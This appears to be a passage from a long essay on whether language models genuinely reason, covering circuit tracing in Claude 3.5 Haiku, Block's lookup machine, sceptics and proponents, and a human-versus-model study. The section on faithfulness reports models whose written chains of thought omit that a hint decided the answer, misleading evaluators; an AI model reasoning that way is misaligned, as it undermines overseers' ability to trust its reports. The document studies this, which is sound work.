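Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, looked for reasoning steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, with units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They removed the weak links and drew the rest as a diagram. The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by altering the features in that model and observing its output.

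The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step affected the answer, although the model never wrote it down. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both a remembered association and a two-step inference contributed to the answer.

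A second case concerned planning. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line, which suggests it did not wait until the end to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". This is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can choose a later word in advance and build a sentence toward it. The evidence covers only one line of verse, so it does not show that the model could plan a long delivery route this way.

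The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured only part of the computation. The prompts were short, and the published cases are successes. Tracing a circuit also does not show how training produced it. The Dallas experiment shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but its training data may have contained many questions of the same form. Training a model on known data and then tracing its circuits would address both how the ability works and where it came from.

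### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The controlled experiments show that a chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, even though reading it looks like a much easier way to see how a model reached that answer. The letter models got every answer right with the wrong intermediate strings. In the equation experiment, the model that listed only operations gave incorrect steps for 16.6% of its correct answers. The model that wrote each new equation never did this unless the researchers interfered with its work.

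The Anthropic team found a similar mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from the method it used.

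That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can also be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought gave other reasons. An evaluator who relied on the chain of thought would have believed that the model worked out an answer it had taken from the prompt.

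Chains of thought can still affect what a model does next. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from a different problem into a solution, the model trained to write every equation usually went on to solve the inserted one. Its next steps depended on the preceding text, which made its reasoning easier to check but also easier to disrupt. When the researchers sometimes inserted a random operation as well, the model trained without intermediate equations got more answers right than the first, apparently because its answers depended less on the steps it wrote.

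An evaluator can use the same kind of interference to test an individual answer, if the harness allows changing one number partway through the chain of thought and having the model continue from there. If the final answer changes to match the false number, the model was using that step. If the model points out the error and recalculates, it was checking its work. If it carries on from the false number and still gives the original answer, that answer probably came from somewhere other than the written steps.

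## Deciding what would count as genuine flexible reasoning

People could still disagree about whether a model had reasoned even if changing a number in its chain of thought showed that it relied on its written steps. Much of the disagreement comes from applying different standards, and one system can meet some and fail others.

### Five standards

The easiest standard to test is whether a system correctly answers a wide range of problems. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates the weakness of this standard with a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training data.

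Success on new problems is a stricter standard. For the lesion network, new problems might be photographs from a clinic that never uses rulers. A pocket calculator meets this standard for addition, since it correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before. But it learns nothing, so it fails Chollet's standard of learning from little experience. Whether GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in hidden games meets Chollet's standard depends on how much it had practised on similar games.

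Some people count reasoning as genuine only if it uses the right internal procedure, though they rarely specify which procedures they would accept. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 would qualify if any method that reliably gives correct sums is acceptable, but not if the only acceptable method is carrying the 1.

Understanding is harder to define. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of n. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*,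 argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one does not yet do so. Their standard depends on what readers gain from a proof, so a system that reasons perfectly could still fail it.

Consciousness is a separate question that test scores cannot settle, because two systems might give the same answers even if only one of them were conscious.

### Block's lookup machine

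In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses perfectly without thinking. He was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. In Block's improved version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

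Imagine that programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

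Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so contributes nothing to the brilliant games that result.

If Block is right about the machine, sensible behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of it. Similarly, a wet street is good evidence of rain unless someone has been hosing it. A good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence if the system could plausibly have produced it without thinking. Block also doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent, as long as they did not merely look up their replies.

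McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody has to write the table by hand. If an intelligent program existed, software could convert it into a table of everything it would say. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This weakens Block's claim that the table is obviously mindless. But McDermott sets aside tables that people create by acting out all the replies, so the table's history still matters, and a conversation doesn't reveal it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also rejects Block's conclusion, but on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, whatever its internal process.

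### From stored replies to stored patterns

Block considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark would help, because only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target was a definition.

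A large language model that converses well on almost any subject must construct most of its replies, because its training data is too small to contain them. Nadgir and colleagues estimate that such a model is trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Even if every token were a complete stored reply, the model could cover only a tiny share of the conversations people might start.

A model could still construct new answers from stored patterns. For example, a table of sums for every pair of numbers with up to 20 digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries, but a table for adding two digits, with or without a carried 1, needs only 200. Combined with a simple rule for moving from column to column, the small table still involves lookup, but it works for numbers that nobody has added before.

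Nadgir and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial reasoning paths in which each step depended only on the last few symbols. In some cases, the networks saw as few as one in 100 billion of the possible paths but, by reusing patterns, learned to reproduce more than 95% of them. The researchers then changed how the symbols were labelled in different parts of each path, while keeping the underlying structure the same. The networks now needed many more examples, which suggests that they had learned the visible steps and not the structure behind them.

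Nadgir and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum. On that view, a model that reuses patterns may still be reasoning. To judge whether it is, an evaluator has to find out how general the patterns are and whether the model picks a suitable one when the problem changes.

### The sceptics

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They argued that a language model stitches together words according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to finding a mind behind fluent language. Mitchell makes the related argument that people, unlike language models, learn by intervening in the world and care about the consequences.

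This argument is stronger against claims of understanding than against claims of reasoning. A formal proof is correct because each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whatever the symbols refer to. A system whose words had no connection to the world could therefore still reason well in mathematics, but its success there would not show that it knew what its words mean in ordinary conversation.

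Mitchell now objects mainly that AI reasoning is unreliable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she accepts that chains of thought improve results, but says that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. She wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them when their answers are hard to check. One of her examples, in an essay for The Yale Review, is weak because it relies on Apple's experiment with irrelevant details in school mathematics problems, which the 2026 rerun called into question.

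Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls what reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He argues that the chain of thought fills the context window with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mumble to jog their memory. His laboratory found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. According to Quanta Magazine, another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote on mathematics questions had little effect on their answers.

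These experiments are good evidence against treating a chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that no reasoning took place. A network can use a step it never writes down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Texas in the Dallas question. The term "approximate retrieval" also needs a narrower definition. If it covers every new combination of old material, it also covers much of human mathematics, and no result could refute the claim that models only do approximate retrieval. Kambhampati's claim that training limits how many steps a model can follow is more testable. Testers could compare how well models follow long procedures that are common in training data with how well they follow equally long ones that are rare.

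Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. In October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI's proofs might be a step toward artificial general intelligence or might have no generality at all. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. After the Riemann proof, he called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but gave much of the credit to months of guidance from Alpöge, the proof checker Lean, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He compared it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that were little use for anything else.

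### Those who hold that models reason

The comparison with Deep Blue fits some results better than others. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, and Sébastien Bubeck, who works there, said it reasoned as a person would and indicated that it had not used Lean.

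The best argument for this position is that the model had no published solution to retrieve. It is harder to check whether the model reasoned as a person would, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of its chain of thought. Bubeck also blames the failures in Apple's puzzle experiment on a training quirk in older models. GPT-5's success with much longer plans shows that such failures were not permanent, but it doesn't confirm his explanation.

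Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models understand the world but are uneven. In 2023 he argued that a network must learn about the world in order to predict text about it accurately. In autumn 2025 he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both claims can be true, because a network may represent part of the world accurately but fail to use that knowledge when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

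Commentators also disagree about what the proofs imply for future AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as expecting the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus also links the methods to testing, but thinks reliable tests are rare outside mathematics. The two disagree mainly about how much valuable work can be tested, and Yudkowsky thinks the testable work includes improving AI itself.

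Some of these sceptics have conceded a good deal, though none announced a change of side in 2026. Kambhampati, who argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan, now accepts that reasoning models solve hard problems and mainly disputes how they do it. Mitchell also accepts that these models work, but was still arguing in August, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that AI does not think or reason as people do. Marcus has moved less, and presents the Riemann proof as confirming his 2024 prediction that methods with formal checks would help mathematics more than other fields.

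### People and models on everyday questions

Many sceptical arguments assume that people reason from general principles and are not distracted by irrelevant details. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption with 142 people and 46 language models. They wrote 433 questions about everyday causes, positions and directions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The possible answers are that the soup gets warmer or colder, and the intended answer is "colder".

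People answered 71% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Small changes that should not have mattered often changed their answers. For example, 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Many models had trouble with the same questions. Gemma 4 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, matched people most closely and was right 61% of the time. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, though the match on individual questions was looser. The strongest models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people less closely because they avoided many human mistakes.

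Carelessness doesn't explain most of the human errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group to retry the questions they had answered incorrectly, people tended to repeat their mistakes and even justify them. (The paper gives the size of this group as both 70 and 49.) But some of the mistakes may be sensible interpretations. People expect a story to mention a stove for a reason, and stew usually gets hot on one, so they may assume the writer meant the stew to be heated. The options did not include "stays the same". Adding it would have helped separate misunderstanding from bad reasoning.

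The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information between words. They first changed a detail that affects the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and then one that does not, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activity from the changed question into the original to see which kind of change it responded to more. Switching off the heads that responded most to irrelevant content quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's, while switching off those that responded most to abstract relations had less effect than switching off random heads. Combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern.

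The experiment shows that these content-sensitive heads help produce the similarity. But switching them off also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did, so some of the lost similarity may come from general damage to the model. These heads also tend to lie in earlier layers, where damage can affect all later layers. No one examined the human participants' brains, so the results cannot show that human brains use the same mechanism.

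Making mistakes similar to people's does little to show that the models reason well, since the most humanlike model was also among the less accurate. The study does suggest that people are less reliable on quick everyday questions than we might assume. In another experiment, cited by Studdiford and Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd. If errors caused by irrelevant details proved that a system cannot reason, they would also prove that people cannot.

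This does not invalidate the distinction between pattern matching and flexible reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people can step back, notice a mistake and apply a rule. They suspect that the strongest models do well because they form more suitable abstractions for each task, but could not inspect those models to check. Most of the models they tested had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

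The similarity between people and models may not extend far beyond reasoning about everyday causes. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that pattern matching suits everyday situations because the details usually matter, whereas logic and arithmetic require people to ignore details, often using pen and paper. People and models diverged sharply on altered riddles. Comparing them on planning or mathematics would require separate questions, with both given the same working space and time to check their answers.

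### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim about a system | Evidence needed | Commonest wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| It gives right answers over a wide range | Fresh questions from across the whole range, including rare cases | Right answers must come from a sound method |
| It solves new problems | Proof that no solution was available in training, and a record of human help and failed attempts | A new answer required a new method, or the ability will carry over to every field |
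| It learns from little experience | A count of the examples it needed, including earlier practice on similar tasks | Few moves in a new game mean little experience |
| It uses a sound internal procedure | Experiments that change a step and predict how the answer will change | A sensible chain of thought shows how the model found the answer |
| It only matches patterns | Familiar, altered and reworded versions of the same problem, with failures tied to the resemblance | One foolish mistake proves that it never reasons |
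| It reasons as people do | The same questions under the same conditions, on several kinds of task, plus evidence about how each reaches its answers | Similar mistakes mean the same mechanism |
| It understands | A definition that specifies what the system must be able to do, and a test of that | Fluent language proves understanding, or a strange error disproves it |
| It is conscious | A well-supported theory of which processes produce experience | An intelligent system must be conscious |
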